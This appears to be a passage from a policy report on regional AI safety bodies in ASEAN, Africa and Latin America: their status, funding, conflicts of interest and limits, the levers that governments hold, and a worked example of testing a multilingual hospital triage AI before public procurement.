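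The ASEAN AI Safety Network will support two existing groups of ASEAN officials, build members' skills, and promote safety research and the safe adoption of AI, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). Membership is voluntary, and the network's output will not be binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that ASEAN leaders left ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model". Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and agreed to base the network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

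The network is also meant to work with companies and with ASEAN's partner governments, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). Its link to the two groups of officials should help it learn which decisions are coming up and get its results to ministries. However, scientists would need some protection if they found that one government was promoting an unsafe product.

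In July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general promised that the network would be "formally established within this year" (Kao 2026, *Remarks At the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). No news of a launch had appeared by early December.

ASEAN's leaders have paid more attention to AI as a source of growth. In the economic section of their May 2026 summit statement, they welcomed an AI hub for small firms and a shared computing facility but did not mention the safety network (ASEAN, 2026, published by the National University of Singapore). According to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026), Singapore, which chairs ASEAN next, plans to focus on smaller firms and data flows and to align members' approaches to AI governance more closely.

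The closest thing to a regional assessment came from outside government. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) combined country reports with findings from a series of expert roundtables. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, produced it jointly. No ASEAN body had to respond to it.

### Latin America, the Caribbean and the rest of the list

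In October 2023 about 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments signed a declaration on AI ethics in Santiago and set out to create an intergovernmental council. They met again in Montevideo a year later and agreed on a work plan. Ministries hold these meetings, which UNESCO and a development bank help organise. UNESCO also sponsored a policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

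Latin America has a regular assessment, the Latin American AI Index, which Chile's national AI centre and the UN's economic commission for the region have published since 2023. It compares countries' infrastructure, research, skills and governance, so a minister can learn from it that a neighbouring country has more AI researchers. It does not cover whether a product is safe for patients or how criminals use AI.

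| Body | Main job | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APET | Assesses new technologies for the AU | Active, with AI as one subject among many |
| Africa AI Council | Coordinates policy and promotes AI | Established in November 2025, with six working groups |
| African safety task force | Would advise on safety and security | Proposed by researchers |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Coordinates safety policy, training and research | Leaders' declaration in 2025, launch promised for 2026 |
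| Latin American and Caribbean AI council | Would coordinate policy | Planned since 2023 |
| Latin American AI Index | Assesses readiness for AI | Published since 2023 |

A body that promotes AI can still assess it honestly, but it has a conflict of interest. If investors judge the Africa AI Council by how much money it attracts, its staff will be reluctant to publish a finding that would deter investors.

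### What a regional panel could not see

Developers decide who may test a model before its release, and they have little reason to invite a panel from a small market. A panel in Nairobi or Santiago could test a released model like any other customer and download any model published in full. But the panel would learn about a dangerous ability only after the public could use it.

Such a panel would also lack company data. The developer of a chatbot knows how often users in Kenya ask it about chest pain and how often its safeguards fail in Swahili. Outsiders can write test questions, but they can't see what real patients asked unless the company or a hospital shares its records.

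A regional panel could run some tests of AI systems without much computing power. ASEAN's new shared facility provides 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, reaches about one petaflop at the low precision used for training, so the facility may be equivalent to four to about a hundred of these chips, depending on how ASEAN measured it. The leading companies have hundreds of thousands of them. Nobody could build a leading model on ASEAN's facility or study one in depth, but checking a few thousand of a model's answers to patients takes very little computing.

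The most serious weakness is that the region's governments cannot order a developer in California or Hangzhou to change a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine its developer, which works because companies want to sell in Europe. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the product.

Other countries' laws could help an ASEAN panel get evidence that it could not demand itself. Australia's government plans to introduce AI standards in parliament in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations. In November 2026 its prime minister offered ASEAN a partnership that includes work on safety standards but gave little detail on funding, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). The panel would get such evidence if Australia shared its evaluators'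 results with it.

### What governments control without building AI

Governments that don't host a leading developer still decide a good deal about how people use AI:

| Power | What a government could require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Test results in local languages before a hospital or school buys a system | The vendor may not bother to bid |
| Data protection | Conditions for sending patient or student records abroad | The regulator needs staff to check |
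| Telecoms and banking rules | Reports of AI-assisted fraud from banks and mobile-money firms | The rules do not reach the model's developer |
| Data-centre permits | Limits on water and power use, or computing time for local researchers | The company may build next door |
| Votes at the UN | Support for common testing standards | General Assembly resolutions rarely bind anyone |

Regional bodies already support some of these powers. ASEAN has a network of computer emergency teams that share information about attacks, and its members have been writing a guide to policies against online scams. Its ministers have also adopted guidance on sustainable data centres. A panel that examined AI-assisted fraud could therefore send its findings to people who already write advice for regulators.

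Data-centre permits show why neighbouring countries might act together. If Malaysia alone asked for computing time in return for a permit, a company could build in Indonesia instead. The company would find this condition harder to avoid if both countries imposed it, though each would still be tempted to ask for less than the other to attract jobs.

Africa has 54 votes at the UN, ASEAN has 11, and Latin America and the Caribbean have 33, which together make a bare majority of 98 out of 193. These countries rarely vote as one, and the United States can ignore a resolution it dislikes, as its attitude to the UN's own AI panel shows. But small island states got the 1.5°C limit onto the climate agenda with far fewer votes.

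### Why a region might want its own panel

The best argument for regional panels is that some evidence will not be gathered unless somebody in the region asks for it. In IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), a speaker points out that Africa has more than 2,000 languages and warns of cultural bias if outsiders train AI systems in them. No global report will cover all of these languages, but a regional panel could pick the ten that matter most to public services and test how well the main systems handle them.

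Harms also differ by region. Scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are a major problem for ASEAN governments, and AI can help their operators write convincing messages in a victim's language. An assessment for ASEAN could give that problem a full chapter and draw on police and bank records that a global panel would not know about.

Trust is harder to demonstrate, but there are signs that it matters. At the ASEAN summit in November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). On the same day, Australia offered ASEAN its own standards and Malaysia asked for closer work with China on safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). A government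 that hears from Canberra, Beijing and several companies at once might value an opinion from scientists who work for none of them. European governments wanted something similar in the 1980s, when they accepted the RAINS model partly because both sides in the Cold War had paid for it.

A panel could also help governments negotiate. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that countries need common rules and testing standards for AI and perhaps a new institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Diplomats who want such standards to cover Thai or Tagalog will have a stronger case if they have evidence of how AI systems fail in those languages. Vendors would also find it harder to ignore a request for a test if eleven governments made the same request instead of one.

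### Why it might be a waste of scarce people

A panel takes its members away from other work. If 20 experts each give it one day a week, that equals four full-time researchers. Losing that time would make little difference to a large American university, but in many African countries it would leave fewer people to teach students or advise the regulator. The same few people would probably serve on the national, regional and global panels and spend much of their time reviewing one another's drafts.

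Much of a regional report would also repeat the global ones. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Lima as in London, and a panel in Lima would have less access to the evidence. This objection is strong for risks that come from what the most capable models can do, but weak for risks that depend on how people use AI in a particular place.

Panels also risk capture by their funders. The same foundation helped to fund gene-drive research and the AU agency's advice about it, and the African Academy of Sciences lost much of its staff when its donors left. AI vendors add to this risk because they have more to gain from a favourable report than most donors do. A company could influence a panel's report without asking for favourable wording, by offering the panel free use of its models, a few fellowships and a conference. It could then bid for contracts with the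 governments the panel advises.

Governments could avoid most of this by paying for the panel themselves. If a small secretariat cost $2 million a year, for instance, 40 members would owe an average of $50,000 each. European governments agreed to compulsory contributions for their air pollution network in 1984. But a finance ministry has little reason to pay if a foundation will fund the same report, so panels come to depend on donors.

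The arguments against regional panels therefore apply most to a panel that would try to cover all of AI, and less to one that would answer a few questions from ministries each year and leave the study of the most advanced models to others.

### Regional supplements to a global report

A middle option would be a regional supplement to one of the global reports. About ten scientists from the region would read the global draft at the review stage and publish 30 or 40 pages a few months after the main report. They would accept its findings on what AI can do and focus on which findings apply differently in the region, which local harms the report missed, and which data nobody has collected.

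This would use fewer experts and avoid most of the repetition. The delay would do little harm, because local conditions change more slowly than AI does.

Experience with climate reports suggests that a regional supplement would need the endorsement of the UN's AI panel, since the popular regional guides to the IPCC's work lacked that panel's endorsement. The AI panel can publish thematic briefs, so it could endorse a supplement if its members reviewed the text. The UN's regional commissions could help identify the questions to cover. UNECA, the commission for Africa, has already organised a consultation to collect the region's priorities for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Funding would have to come from donors other than the United States, which is leaving both UNECA and its Latin American counterpart.

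A supplement's weakness is that it depends on the global panel's outline and timetable. If the panel spends a year on AI agents, a Caribbean team whose governments want to know about AI in schools has little to build on. In 2025, developing countries asked for more influence over the questions, and a supplement written after the main report would give them little. The supplement would also need a reader with a decision to make, which IPBES's regional assessments mostly lacked.

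### Should public hospitals buy an AI system that advises patients?

Suppose four neighbouring countries want to buy an AI system together for their public hospitals. Patients would text their symptoms in any of five languages, and the system would tell them to stay at home, visit a clinic or go to hospital at once. In January 2027 the countries' health ministers ask a regional panel for advice.

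A useful question would be whether, in each of the five languages, any available system directs adults with new symptoms at least as well as their current service does, and under what conditions hospitals should use it. "Is AI safe in health care?" would be useless, because the answer depends on the product, the patients and the alternative. The alternative may be a nurse on the telephone in the capital and nothing in the countryside, so the answer to the first question could differ between the two.

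The panel would first need separate results for each language. Suppose patients send 10,000 messages a day and 300 of them describe an emergency. Of those 300, 240 are in English, and the system recognises 98% of them. The other 60 are in a local language, and it recognises 90% of them.

| | English | Local language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a day | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Share recognised | 98% | 90% | 96.4% |
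| Emergencies missed a day | 4.8 | 6 | 10.8 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a 96% success rate, yet more than half of the missed emergencies would come from the fifth of patients who write in the local language.

False alarms also matter. If the system sends 10% of the other 9,700 patients to hospital, 970 people a day will go unnecessarily. A hospital that is already full may then treat real emergencies more slowly, and a test of the software alone would not reveal that delay.

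The evidence would have to come from several places:

| Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in each language | Universities or medical regulators, with the vendor's cooperation |
| What patients do after they receive the advice | Hospitals that have tried a similar system |
| Effects on waiting rooms and staff | Hospital managers |
| Where the vendor stores messages and who can read them | The vendor and the data protection authorities |
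| Cost compared with more nurses | Health and finance ministries |

If no one has tested the system in these languages, the panel has to say so and ask a university to do it. To be 95% sure that the system misses fewer than one emergency in 100, testers would have to give it about 300 emergencies in a language and see no misses. With one miss, they would need about 475. Testing five languages with no misses would take 1,500 conversations. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on every conversation, the work would take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four doctors.

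The panel should send its answer to the committee that writes the tender, because a report addressed to "policymakers" in general might not reach anyone working on the purchase. Medical regulators and data protection authorities should get copies. Ministers could require the committee to publish, within 30 days, which of the panel's conditions it accepted and why it rejected the others.

The panel's deadline depends on the tender. If the committee finishes its draft in August and invites bids on 1 October, the panel has to report by the end of June. By November, vendors would already be bidding on the old terms, and because the contract lasts three years, the hospitals might not get another chance to change them until 2031.

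In June the panel might advise the hospitals to buy the system for the three languages in which it passed, and to have a nurse check the system's advice in the other two. The panel might also want the vendor to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the underlying model, since a new version could do better in English and worse in a local language. One of the four governments might still reject the purchase because it would rather hire nurses, which would be a reasonable use of the same report if it could afford to hire them.
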